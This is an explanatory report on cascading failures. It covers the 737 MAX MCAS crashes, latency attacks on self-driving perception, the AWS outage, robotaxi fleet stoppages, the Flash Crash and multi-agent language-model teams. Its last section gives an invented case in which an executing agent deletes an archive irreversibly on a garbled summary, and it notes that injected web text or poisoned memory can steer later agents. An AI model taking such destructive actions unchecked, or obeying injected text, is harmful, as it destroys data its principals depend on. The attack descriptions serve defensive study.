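The expected loss can be well below the bound. Even if a single mistake ruined the rest of the run, about 90% of runs would contain no mistake, and the others would lose about half their steps. The average loss would be 4.9 steps, roughly half the bound. If the program could recover, and needed five steps on average to get back to the middle of the lane, the expected loss would be about 0.001 × 100 × 5 = 0.5 steps, and it would grow in proportion to T rather than T².

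Ross and Bagnell also proposed two training methods in which the program gradually replaces the expert over several rounds, so that it practices in the situations its own mistakes create. The methods came with stronger guarantees and improved performance in a racing video game and in Mario Bros. Such practice is harder to arrange on a road, because someone has to let the car make mistakes.

### When feedback corrects errors

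Most feedback in a car is helpful. If a gust of wind pushes the car 40 centimetres to the right, the camera measures the offset and the controller steers back. If each correction removes half the remaining offset, the car is 20 centimetres off, then 10, then 5. The controller can do this without measuring the wind, and it would compensate for a slightly bent steering rod in the same way.

This works only if the car's position measurement is correct and arrives in time. In the earlier tests of Baidu's Apollo, false GPS signals caused the same kind of correction to steer the car out of its lane.

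In a simplified example, a car uses a camera to measure its offset every half second and steers back by the full amount. With an up-to-date measurement, an offset of 1 metre disappears in one step. If each measurement arrives one step late, the successive offsets are 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 and 1 metre, and the car keeps swinging from side to side. With a delay of two steps, it swings to 2 metres on the other side and then to 4 metres on the original side. Every measurement is accurate, and every correction would have been right when the camera took the image. A gentler controller that corrected only a quarter of the measured offset would settle despite the one-step delay but take longer to recover from a gust.

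### The Boeing 737 MAX accidents

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months of each other after a corrective loop in each received a false measurement. A program called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) responded to the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle became too large, MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Normally the angle would then fall and MCAS would stop.

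On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a faulty angle-of-attack sensor on its left side. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, shows that at one point the left sensor read 18 degrees nose up while the right one read 3 degrees nose down. KNKT found that MCAS, which automatically lowered the nose when the measured angle was too high, took data only from the left sensor. Lowering the nose couldn't remove the sensor's error of about 21 degrees, so MCAS kept detecting the condition it was supposed to correct.

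The pilots could interrupt MCAS by trimming the nose up with a switch on the control column. MCAS usually started again about five seconds after they released the switch. It activated 21 times in a little over five minutes, and each time the crew trimmed the nose back up. They kept the stabiliser setting mostly between 4.5 and 6.3 units (a lower number means further nose down) and the aircraft near 5,000 feet.

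The faulty sensor also affected the captain's airspeed and altitude readings and set off a stall warning that shook his control column. The first officer spent more than two minutes on a checklist for unreliable airspeed, a different consequence of the same fault.

The captain then asked the first officer to take over. The first officer also trimmed the nose up, but mostly in shorter bursts.

| Start (UTC) | Automatic nose-down trim | First officer's nose-up response | Lowest stabiliser setting | Pull on the column |
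|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.4 | – |
| 23:31:15 | 3 seconds | 1 second, then 4 | 2.9 | 65 lb (29 kg) |
| 23:31:27 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 | 82 lb (37 kg) |
| 23:31:43 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 | 93 lb (42 kg) |

In less than a minute, MCAS had trimmed the nose down for 23 seconds and the first officer had trimmed it back up for 10. By then the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet a minute. MCAS activated once more, and the recording ended a second later. All 189 people on board died.

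MCAS repeated the same decision at each activation, starting from wherever the previous exchange with the crew had left the stabiliser. In the loop Ross and Bagnell analysed, by contrast, decisions get worse as the situation becomes less familiar. The crew had masked the error all 21 times, which would suggest an error permeability of zero. But that record was a poor guide to the next activation, because masking depended on who was flying and how long he held the switch.

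The aircraft had similar problems on its previous flight, after technicians installed the faulty sensor. That crew switched off the stabiliser's electric motor, which broke the feedback loop, and flew on to Jakarta. According to KNKT, the crew's entry in the defect log was incomplete and nobody corrected the problem.

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed, killing all 157 people on board. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023) quotes the Ethiopian investigators, who attributed the dive to "repetitive and uncommanded airplane-nose-down inputs" triggered by a single faulty sensor. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) agreed that false sensor values made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. It disagreed about why the sensor had failed, though either cause would have started the same loop. The Ethiopian report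 blamed an electrical fault, while the NTSB concluded that something, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane.

Boeing later changed MCAS so that it turns on only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and is limited so that pilots can always override it with the control column. The single-activation rule probably matters most if both sensors fail in the same way. Comparing the sensors wouldn't reveal the fault, but the error could no longer build up over repeated activations.

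### Late data

A correct output that arrives late is an error for the next component, because it describes a situation that has passed. At 30 metres per second, a delay of half a second means that the car has travelled

30 × 0.5 = 15 metres

since the camera took the image. A stationary obstacle that the detector correctly placed 50 metres ahead is now only 35 metres away. Time therefore couples components even when every value they exchange is right. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, define the slack of a computing task as its deadline minus the time at which it finishes. A negative value means that the task has missed its deadline.

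A component that knows how old its data are can partly compensate. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Impact Analysis of Inference Time Attack of Perception Sensors on Autonomous Vehicles*, gave their simulated car a prediction step that assumes other vehicles keep their speed and works out where they should be by now. If a vehicle ahead is instead braking at 6 metres per second squared, the calculated position is wrong by

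½ × 6 × t²

which is 0.75 metres after half a second but 27 metres after three seconds, if the vehicle is still moving. Three seconds is roughly the delay that Chen and colleagues studied. They attacked a detector that normally takes about 0.1 seconds per image, and found that the delay could endanger both the car and other traffic at a junction with traffic lights. Extrapolation is no help with the lights themselves, since nothing in an old image of a green light shows that it has since turned red.

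Delays can also accumulate. If a camera delivers an image every 100 milliseconds and the software needs 120 milliseconds to process each one, the software falls 20 milliseconds further behind with every image. After 50 images, it is one second late. It could catch up by skipping old images, and a timeout would have a similar effect, but this replaces late data with missing data. In one system that Gu and colleagues describe, the protections against overload left a choice between a collapse in processing speed and discarding 96.7% of the data.

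#### Delays that grow along the chain

A short gap in perception can cause a longer delay in braking. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) describes simulations in which a car on a motorway temporarily stopped detecting the vehicle ahead. When the gap lasted more than 0.4 seconds, emergency braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and the car crashed in 27.3% of runs. The crashes happened after the vehicle reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object and, like Uber's software in Tempe, had lost the history it needed. In stop-and-go traffic, collisions were rarer, but the car came within a metre of another vehicle in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% normally.

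*LAVQA* (2025) reports a similar effect in a system where a person helps a driverless car decide what to do. In a right-turn scenario, delaying the data by 200 milliseconds made the system detect a collision risk 0.41 seconds late and rate it as high 0.75 seconds late. With a delay of 300 milliseconds or more, it detected the risk but didn't rate it as high before the collision. Delay mattered less when the car was merging into traffic, because the danger developed more slowly, and a delay of 400 milliseconds postponed the first warning by only 0.48 seconds.

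### How much delay a car can tolerate

*Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes tests that added a fixed delay to driving networks, without any attacker. With up to 100 milliseconds of added delay, the car completed at least 91% of its routes. At 150 milliseconds, collisions rose sharply. At 200 milliseconds, the car completed at most 8% of its routes and collided in 83% to 100% of runs.

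A sudden drop would be expected if the car had a little slack and then used it up. The swinging car in the earlier example also shows how a modest increase in delay can make a stable steering loop unstable, though the reported figures don't establish that this was the cause.

The 150-millisecond limit doesn't apply to every driving task. At Nascimento and colleagues' simulated junction, a delay almost twice as long had no measurable effect on collisions. Their car had to choose a gap between other vehicles, whereas a car that steers from camera images needs a correction many times a second. A manufacturer therefore can't assume that a delay found safe in one test is safe for a different vehicle, or even for a different manoeuvre by the same vehicle.

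### Attacks that overload perception

An attacker can cause a delay by giving the software more work. The first such attacks on cars' cameras targeted the object detector. Many detectors propose thousands of overlapping boxes per image and then compare them to remove duplicates, so an image that produces many extra boxes takes longer to process. But detectors commonly limit the number of boxes they pass on, which also limits the extra work for the tracker.

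*SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that gets around this limit by exploiting the tracker's memory, which protected the car from altered stop signs in the earlier tests. The attack makes false objects appear in one part of the image until the tracker accepts them, then moves on to another part and returns to the first just before the tracker would delete the objects there. If the detector passes on at most 300 boxes per image and the tracker keeps lost objects for 60 images, the tracker's list could in theory grow to 18,000 objects, and it has to compare them with every new detection.

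The researchers first measured processing times on recorded video. They then modelled the delays and injected them into Apollo in a driving simulator, where another vehicle either changed lanes or crossed a junction with a stop sign. The table compares SlowTrack with two earlier attacks on detectors, Phantom Sponges and Overload. Each cell gives the processing time per image and the share of 20 simulated drives that ended in a crash.

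| Tracker | Phantom Sponges | Overload | SlowTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | 199 ms, 15% | 411 ms, 35% | 1,082 ms, 95% |
| FairMOT | 359 ms, 20% | 914 ms, 40% | 1,731 ms, 100% |
| ByteTrack | 188 ms, 0% | 427 ms, 40% | 621 ms, 85% |
| BoT-SORT | 2,460 ms, 45% | 3,195 ms, 50% | 4,101 ms, 100% |

Without an attack, the car never crashed. SlowTrack caused crashes in 95% of drives on average. (The paper's introduction gives 70%, but its detailed results support the higher figure.)

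Longer delays went with more crashes for each tracker, but not across trackers. The vehicle crashed in 85% of drives with ByteTrack, where the delay averaged 621 milliseconds, but in only half of drives with BoT-SORT, where it averaged more than three seconds. With so few drives, chance may explain some of that difference, but probably not all of it. The delays were measured on recorded video and may not match those in the simulator, and the averages don't show whether the longest delays came at dangerous moments. The experiment is good evidence that SlowTrack is more dangerous than the older attacks, but it doesn't show how long a delay must be to cause a crash.

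#### From a slow component to a missed deadline

SlowTrack increased tracking time about 450-fold on average, but the time for detection and tracking together only about 28-fold, because tracking is normally a small part of the work. Gu and colleagues give a simple formula for when a slow component makes the whole chain miss its deadline. If the stages run one after another, the component must become slower by a factor of more than

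1 + (D/T − 1) / f

where *T* is the chain's normal processing time, *D* the deadline and *f* the component's normal share of T. Suppose the chain takes 50 milliseconds, the deadline is 100, and tracking accounts for a tenth of the time. Tracking must then become more than 11 times slower. An attack that makes it ten times slower would look alarming in a test of the tracker and cause no missed deadline in the car.

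The bottleneck can also move from the detector to the tracker. Some newer detectors don't compare boxes to remove duplicates, so extra objects don't slow them down. In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) attacked three of these detectors on a small computer of the kind a vehicle might carry. Detection time stayed within 1% of normal, but the false objects slowed the tracker that received the detector's output.

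The effect depended on how much the attackers altered the image. When they changed each pixel's brightness by at most about 3% of its full range, the chain with the ByteTrack tracker became 1.09 to 1.47 times slower and missed none of its 33-millisecond deadlines. At about 13%, one detector missed 62% of deadlines with the same tracker and all of them with another. The researchers treat the larger change, which would be much harder to hide, as a stress test.

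#### Doubts about the attacks in practice

In an independent evaluation discussed in the Gu survey, Monteuuis and colleagues tested four of the older detector attacks on 15 versions of the YOLO detector. An attack designed for one version or size generally didn't work on another. They concluded that the attacks couldn't produce enough extra boxes to use up a time budget of 100 to 500 milliseconds on a graphics processor. On an ordinary processor, the attacks could delay YOLOv5 by up to two seconds but YOLOv8 by less than half a second, because the newer version passes on fewer boxes. They didn't test attacks on trackers, so their results may not apply to SlowTrack.

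SlowTrack and TrackFlood both alter the camera's digital images directly and assume that the attacker knows how the detector works internally. Ma and colleagues say it is still unclear whether their attack would work on a road. *SlowPerception* (2024) comes closer to road conditions by using a projector to put the pattern into real driving scenes. It caused an average delay of 2.5 seconds and filled the tracker's list with about 1,900 objects. Its 97% collision rate comes from a simulator. An attacker would also need to set up a projector where the car will pass. *CP-FREEZER* (2025) sends the disruptive data in messages between vehicles instead of through the camera.

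A successful attack can disable a car without causing a collision if the car detects that its perception is late and stops safely. Gu and colleagues recommend that researchers who report a crash rate also state what the car does with late results, since the same delay can otherwise look either harmless or deadly.

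## Cascades between separate autonomous systems

A driverless car can handle a delay in its own perception by detecting it and stopping. If a hundred cars do this within a few minutes, they block the roads and trap working vehicles behind them. Each car is a complete system with its own sensors and brakes, so the problem must have reached them from outside.

Failure can spread from one system to another through a shared service. Many cars may depend on the same map server, mobile network or control room, and they are all affected if it fails. Failure can also spread when one system stops and others have to take on its load. The third route is mutual reaction, as when one car brakes and the car behind it brakes harder.

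A cascade through a shared service resembles a common-cause failure, but the cause is another system, and the dependent systems may have made it fail by overloading it.

### Ten servers at 85% of capacity

Suppose ten identical servers share a job equally, and each runs at 85% of its capacity. If one fails, the other nine have to run at 94%. If a second fails, the remaining eight would have to run at 106%, which they can't. In general, if *N* servers run at a load *u* and *k* of them fail, then

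load on each remaining server = u × N / (N − k)

The spare capacity is slack in Perrow's sense. It starts at one and a half servers, so the group can absorb one failure but not a second. The first failure uses up two thirds of the slack without customers noticing.

The outcome depends on how the servers handle the excess load. If overload makes them crash, the next crash leaves seven servers with a load of 121%, and those soon crash too. If they reject the excess, about 6% of requests fail and the rest go through normally.

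If the servers put excess requests in a queue, the overload builds up more slowly. Suppose 850 requests arrive every second and each of the eight working servers can answer 100. The queue then grows by 50 requests a second. After two minutes, 6,000 requests are waiting, and a new one takes 7.5 seconds to reach the front. If the customers' programs give up after five seconds and try again, the servers spend their time answering abandoned requests, while the repeated requests add to the load. The overload can continue even after an engineer has repaired one of the broken servers.

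Two extra servers would lower the load to 71% and let the group survive three failures instead of one. But the owner would have to pay for capacity it seldom needs, so many groups of machines run closer to their limit.

### Two networks that depend on each other

Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) shows how failures travel back and forth between two networks that depend on each other in this way.

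In the model, each node (a power station or a computer) depends on one randomly chosen partner in the other network. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main body of its own network. The cascade starts when some power stations fail at random. Their partner computers fail too, which cuts other computers off from the main computer network. The power stations that relied on those computers then fail, and so on until no more nodes fail.

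Let *p* be the share of nodes that survive the initial failure, *k* the average number of links per node within a network, and *P* the share still working at the end. For networks with randomly placed links, the equations are

one network alone: P = p × (1 − e^(−kP))
two interdependent networks: P = p × (1 − e^(−kP))²

The square appears because a node must now belong to the main body of both networks. With four links per node, the equations give these results.

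| Nodes that survive the initial failure | Still working at the end, one network | Still working at the end, two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 96% |
| 80% | 76% | 71% |
| 70% | 65% | 56% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 61% | 54% | 0% |
| 40% | 26% | 0% |
| 25% | 0% | 0% |

The single network shrinks gradually and disappears only when three quarters of its nodes have failed. The pair looks only somewhat weaker at first, then collapses completely when the initial damage rises from 38% to 39%. In general, a single network breaks up when *p* falls to 1/k, and a pair when *p* falls to about 2.46/k.

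Close to that threshold, a collapse can take a while to become apparent. Buldyrev and colleagues simulated networks of 128,000 nodes and found that the working part shrank, stayed almost the same size for many stages, and then either survived or collapsed. An engineer watching during those stages might well think the network had stabilized.

In the model, a few very well connected hubs make a pair of interdependent networks more vulnerable to random failures, because a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network that is easily cut off. Hubs have the opposite effect in a single network, which resists random failures better with a few hubs than when all its nodes have similar numbers of links.

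These results assume that every node depends totally on its partner, that nobody repairs anything, and that the networks are large enough for random variation to average out. (In a small network the threshold is less sharp, and the same amount of damage may or may not bring it down.) Real power stations can usually run for a while without their computers, and many computers have batteries. This matters because, in a later paper that *Modeling and Analysis of Cascading Failures in Interdependent Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) cites, Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin report that weaker coupling between the networks turns the abrupt collapse into a gradual one. The model therefore gives a good reason to install batteries, but it can't predict when a particular city will lose power.

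### The Amazon Web Services outage

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other companies. A failure at its data centres in northern Virginia began on the night of 19 October 2025 and lasted more than fourteen hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the failure to automated programs that interfered with each other.

DynamoDB is a database that customers and many other AWS services rely on. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's address directory. One program, the Planner, regularly creates a new plan of which addresses to list. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, apply the plans. They run independently in different places so that updates continue if one fails.

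That night one Enactor was unusually slow. Before starting, it had correctly confirmed that its plan was newer than the one in use. While it worked through the list, a second Enactor applied a much newer plan and began to delete old ones. The slow Enactor then overwrote the new plan with its old one, which the second Enactor deleted because it was out of date. The deletion removed every address for the regional database and left the records in a state that no Enactor could update, so people had to repair them by hand.

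Each Enactor followed its instructions, but the slow one's check had gone out of date, like an old image of a green light.

#### Why recovery took so long

Engineers restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m., less than three hours after the failure began, but most of the disruption came after they had fixed this original fault.

AWS uses a management program to track the physical servers that run customers' virtual machines. The program holds a lease on each server and has to use the database to renew it every few minutes. During the outage the leases gradually ran out. When the database came back, the program tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and it works like the queue in front of the eight overloaded servers. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14 engineers limited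 the incoming work and began restarting parts of the program, and by 5:28 it had recovered all the leases.

The backlog then spread to the program that sends network settings to new virtual machines, so new machines started but couldn't yet communicate. A separate system, which checks the health of the machines behind AWS's load balancers (the devices that spread traffic among them), tested some of them too early. It took them out of service, put them back after the next successful check, and then often took them out again. This switching overloaded the health checks, and the delays triggered an automatic response that withdrew whole groups of machines. Where the remaining capacity was too small for the traffic, customers' applications produced errors.

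This was load transfer, except that many of the withdrawn machines were healthy. At 9:36 engineers switched off the automatic withdrawal, and the connection errors stopped.

A smaller incident the same night shows why it matters how a component fails. AWS's customer support site moved to another region, as planned. Its designers had set it to bypass a program that holds account details if that program gave no usable answer. But the program returned invalid answers, and the site locked out legitimate customers. Avižienis and colleagues would call this an unsignalled failure, whereas the designers had prepared for a signalled one.

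Virtual machines that were already running kept running, and customers with copies of their databases in other regions could use those. But some users of Redshift, an AWS data-analysis service, couldn't log in anywhere in the world for about an hour and a half, because the login process had a hidden dependence on a program in Virginia.

For companies outside AWS, the outage was the failure of a shared service. The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* reports that thousands of sites and apps crashed or ran badly, including Signal and Snapchat. It also notes that AWS's summary doesn't explain why the repair took so long. The summary is still strong evidence about the mechanism, because it gives the sequence of events almost minute by minute and is unflattering to the company.

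### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

Two months later, a similar queue formed at a shared service made up partly of people. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out the traffic lights. Waymo had more than 800 driverless cars in the area, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. Some of them stood at junctions with their hazard lights on.

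The cars were designed to treat a junction with a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But the cars occasionally sent requests for staff to confirm that they were making the safest choice. With so many lights out at once, these requests came in a "concentrated spike", staff fell behind in answering them, and waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service and instructed its cars to pull over and park.

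Waymo gives no figures for the requests or the staff, but a made-up example shows how suddenly such a service can fail. Suppose 800 cars normally send 10 requests a minute in total and the staff can answer 40. Every car gets a prompt reply, and most of the staff have little to do. When the lights go out, the cars send 60 requests a minute, and the queue grows by up to 20 cars a minute. After five minutes, about 80 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another two minutes, possibly in the middle of a junction.

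A small team can serve a large fleet because cars normally need help at different times, but the power cut made them need it all at once. Asking for confirmation was a sensible precaution for any single car, and Waymo says it had worked in smaller outages. However, the company had introduced the practice when its fleet was smaller, and it no longer suited the larger fleet.

Other reports suggest another cause. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) says that the power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks, and notes the risk of cars losing contact with the people who help them. Waymo's account doesn't mention this. The remedy depends on the cause, because extra staff would shorten a queue of requests but couldn't answer a car whose request never arrived. Both problems may have occurred in different parts of the city.

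Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests by sending its cars information about regional outages, so that they could cross dark junctions with less hesitation. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, whose analysis of Californian crashes came up earlier, calls for federal rules that would go further and require backup remote operations for a catastrophic failure. The same article quotes Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, who thinks regulators should now demand proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could knock out the traffic lights, damage the phone network and block roads at the same time, so a fix for dark traffic lights alone would probably not be enough.

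### Fleet stoppages in 2026

A larger stoppage followed in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026, when more than 100 driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stalled on the city's roads. Police began to receive calls at about 8:57 p.m., according to Zhang (2026), in *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*. In the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026), one passenger describes a screen that promised staff within five minutes, though nobody came. Others were afraid to get out because their taxi had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Nobody was hurt, but The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites local reports that some passengers sat in their taxis for nearly two hours.

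The police blamed a "system failure" without saying which system. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, says that the taxis lost their connection to Baidu's central computers, which triggered a rule to minimise risk by stopping where they were. It also reports several rear-end collisions. A lost connection is consistent with so many cars stopping at once, but the commentary cites no official finding, and a fault in software that all the cars shared could have had much the same visible effect.

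If the commentary is right, stopping was the cars' safe state, and their designers had presumably judged it by how one stopped car affects traffic. Other drivers can get around one stopped taxi, but a hundred can close the roads that rescuers need. According to the commentary, a draft Chinese standard finished in June would require a self-driving system to handle an unstable connection without relying on remote help.

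Baidu's taxis in Wuhan were still parked under covers in early July. Later that month, San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that China had reinstated its robotaxi authorisations after suspending them for several months.

Smaller stoppages can have much simpler causes. On 4 July 2026, holiday traffic trapped about a dozen Waymo cars, and some ran out of battery, as Clark (2026) describes in *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*. The problem was local and could also have affected electric cars with human drivers.

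### The Flash Crash

Baidu and Waymo each control their own fleet and can change how every car in it behaves. In a financial market, trading programs belong to competitors, and each program reacts to the price changes the others cause.

On 6 May 2010, US share prices had been falling all day on bad economic news from Europe when, at 2:32 p.m., a large investment fund began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The two market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, described these events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote at length in *The Flash Crash*.

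The fund's program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. This rule makes some sense because heavy trading often means there are plenty of buyers, but volume also rises when fast traders pass the same contracts back and forth. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then raise the volume to 30,000 by trading among themselves, the program sells 2,700, even though no new buyer has appeared.

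The actual program sold about 35,000 contracts in the first thirteen minutes, or nearly 2,700 a minute, and finished the sale in twenty. The fund had once taken more than five hours to sell the same number using a mixture of manual trading and programs that did take account of price and time, according to regulators quoted in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010).

The market's slack consisted of traders willing to buy now and sell later. Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini trade on that day and the three days before. The traders who normally act as intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts in total, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell. By 2:45, outstanding buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. An automatic five-second pause in trading then interrupted the fall in prices, and they began to recover.

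By then the disruption had spread to other markets. Traders who make money by keeping linked prices in step had bought the cheap E-minis and sold the corresponding shares. This moved the selling pressure to the share market, where buyers for some companies almost vanished. Within twenty minutes, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60% away from their starting prices. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000, but that more than 98% of the shares traded in that period stayed within 10% of their earlier price. Most prices were back to normal by about 3:08.

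The causes of the crash are still disputed. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fastest traders followed the same pattern during the crash as on the previous days, while slower market makers changed theirs. The fast traders therefore did not panic, but they may still have contributed to the crash, because trading that is harmless in a calm market can be harmful when buyers are scarce. The data company Nanex disputed the role of the fund's large sale, arguing that the fund never placed orders that would execute immediately, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders did execute immediately. Bart Chilton, a member of one of the two regulatory commissions, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit".

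### From trading to "flash war"

The military equivalent would be a flash war, in which autonomous weapons start or widen a clash by reacting to each other before anyone can stop them. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, has done much to popularise the idea, and UNIDIR's 2016 diagram includes it.

The argument concerns a crisis in which two hostile forces operate autonomous weapons close together. Each side has programmed its weapons to respond to threats and kept the rules secret, so nobody can test how the two sets of rules interact. A small incident triggers a response from one side's weapons, the other side's weapons respond to that, and the exchange escalates. By the time commanders understand what is happening, people are dead and both governments are under pressure to retaliate.

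Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, defines a system's damage potential as the harm it could do before a person can correct it. For example, if two weapons each take two seconds to respond to the other, and a commander needs thirty seconds to recognise the problem and call a halt, the weapons can respond to each other fifteen times before the commander can stop them.

The type of human control therefore makes a large difference. If a weapon needs a person's approval before each attack, that person has a chance to break the chain at the first step. A weapon that a person only supervises keeps going until the person intervenes, and one that nobody can reach continues until it finishes its task or runs out of ammunition. Only the last two fit the flash war argument well, although approval given within a second or two, without time to think, may not be much of a safeguard.

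Scharre also warns of mass fratricide if many weapons of the same type share a flaw or an enemy hacks them. Such a common-cause failure could happen with no enemy machines nearby.

#### How well the comparison holds

Markets and armed forces share the conditions that made the Flash Crash possible. In both, rivals write the programs, hide them from each other and gain from being faster. They also gain from misleading the other side's programs, so a military opponent has a reason to provoke reactions that could get out of control. The fast traders' behaviour did not change during the crash, which supports the most important step in the argument, that programs can cause serious trouble together without any of them malfunctioning.

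A flash war looks harder to stop than a flash crash. The E-mini trades on a single exchange, which could pause all trading in it at once, but no authority can pause both sides of a battle. Exchanges also cancelled many of the strangest trades afterwards, whereas nobody can undo a missile strike. Falling prices eventually attract bargain hunters, whose buying helps end the fall. Casualties are more likely to provoke revenge, though fear of a wider war gives governments a reason to hold back.

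But a cascade between weapons also looks harder to start than one between trading programs. A trading program can sell thousands of contracts without moving anything. Weapons have to travel, find targets and reload, which takes time that the market didn't have, and they run out of ammunition. This delay varies a great deal. Two swarms of small drones over the same hill may have almost none, while two submarines hunting each other may have hours. The argument that weapons could cascade as trading programs did is probably strongest for cyber weapons and missile defences, which react in seconds or less, and weakest for slow vehicles spread over a large area.

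A minute-long exchange of fire could kill many people, but it becomes a war only if governments decide to continue it. Machines could make that decision harder by causing deaths that neither government intended and each blames on the other. The Flash Crash is no guide to how governments would decide, because prices recovered within the hour and no institution had to decide whether to forgive another.

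The evidence for a flash war is indirect. Scharre noted in 2016 that autonomous weapons generally didn't exist yet, so he had no incident involving them to study. Vignard's 2017 account of "flash conflict" rests on similar reasoning and adds little independent support. Even a real incident might provide less conclusive evidence than the Flash Crash did. Investigators of the crash disagreed even though they had a record of every E-mini trade by every account. After a clash between two armies, each side would have only its own records. Armed forces can run their weapons' software against a simulated opponent, but the result depends on the opponent's rules, which they have to guess.

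## Cascades among language-model agents

Language-model agents affect one another through text, which can carry almost anything, whereas the trading programs in the Flash Crash affected one another only through prices and volumes. A language model is a program that has learned to continue text, and an agent is a language model that can act because software connects it to tools such as a web browser or a company's database. Developers often combine several agents in a team, where one might gather information, another make a plan and a third carry it out.

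Agents in a team are coupled in three main ways. One agent can send another a message. It can write to a shared memory, which others may read long after it has stopped running. Or it can use a tool to change something another agent relies on, such as a file or a calendar. As *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out, an error that nobody checks can pass from one agent to the next.

A language model receives its evidence and its instructions as text in the same input, so a sentence that one agent copied from a web page as background may work as an instruction to the next. A car's detector, by contrast, sends the planner a list in a fixed format. The list can include a cyclist who isn't there, but it can't include an instruction to ignore the radar.

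In December 2025, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, published a top ten for agents that includes cascading failures (Tenable, 2025). Fainstein, in *OWASP ASI08 Says Your Multi-Agent System Needs Cascade Detection*, quotes the entry's definition of a cascade as a failure in which a single fault "propagates across autonomous agents and compounds into system-wide harm". The fault could be a hallucination (a false statement made up by a model), a malicious input, a corrupted tool or a poisoned memory. Henderson and Nagpal, in *Cascading Failures in Agentic AI*, a working draft of the entry, contrast agents with earlier applications, which wrote text for a person to review.

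The definition requires a fault, so it leaves out hidden interactions in Perrow's sense, which can cause harm even when every agent works as intended. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) covers both faults and hidden interactions. Interaction can make an agent's existing failures more or less common, and can also produce failures that no agent has on its own.

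### From an old note to a deleted archive

In an invented example, a company asks a team of three agents to reduce its storage costs. The research agent reads in a two-year-old note that a large archive "can go once the move is finished". Nobody finished the move, but the agent writes in its summary, "The old archive is no longer needed."

The planning agent receives the summary but not the note. It compares the possible savings, finds that the archive costs the most, and writes "Step 1: delete the old archive." The executing agent has permission to delete files, and the instruction is clear and comes from the agent that normally instructs it, so it deletes the archive.

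The false statement changed form at each hand-over, from a condition to a fact, an instruction and finally an action. The first change caused most of the harm because it removed the words "once the move is finished", which would have shown the planner what to check. Unlike a detector, which attaches a confidence score to each object, a summary includes no such warning unless the agent writes one.

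Either of the later agents could have stopped the error from spreading. The planner could have asked for the source, and the executing agent could have checked when someone last opened a file in the archive. But the executing agent's task was to carry out the steps, and nothing in the instruction suggested a reason to check.

The cascade can also continue through memory. Suppose the executing agent records "Deleted the old archive, which was no longer needed" in the team's shared notes. A month later, another research agent reads this and takes it as confirmation that the company finished the move, so the original mistake now appears to have two sources.

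This team had far more slack available than a car on a motorway. A storage bill can wait a week while someone answers a question, so the process was loosely coupled by most of Perrow's criteria. It became tightly coupled because the designers let each agent act immediately on the previous agent's text, and because the last action was irreversible.

### What goes wrong in agent teams

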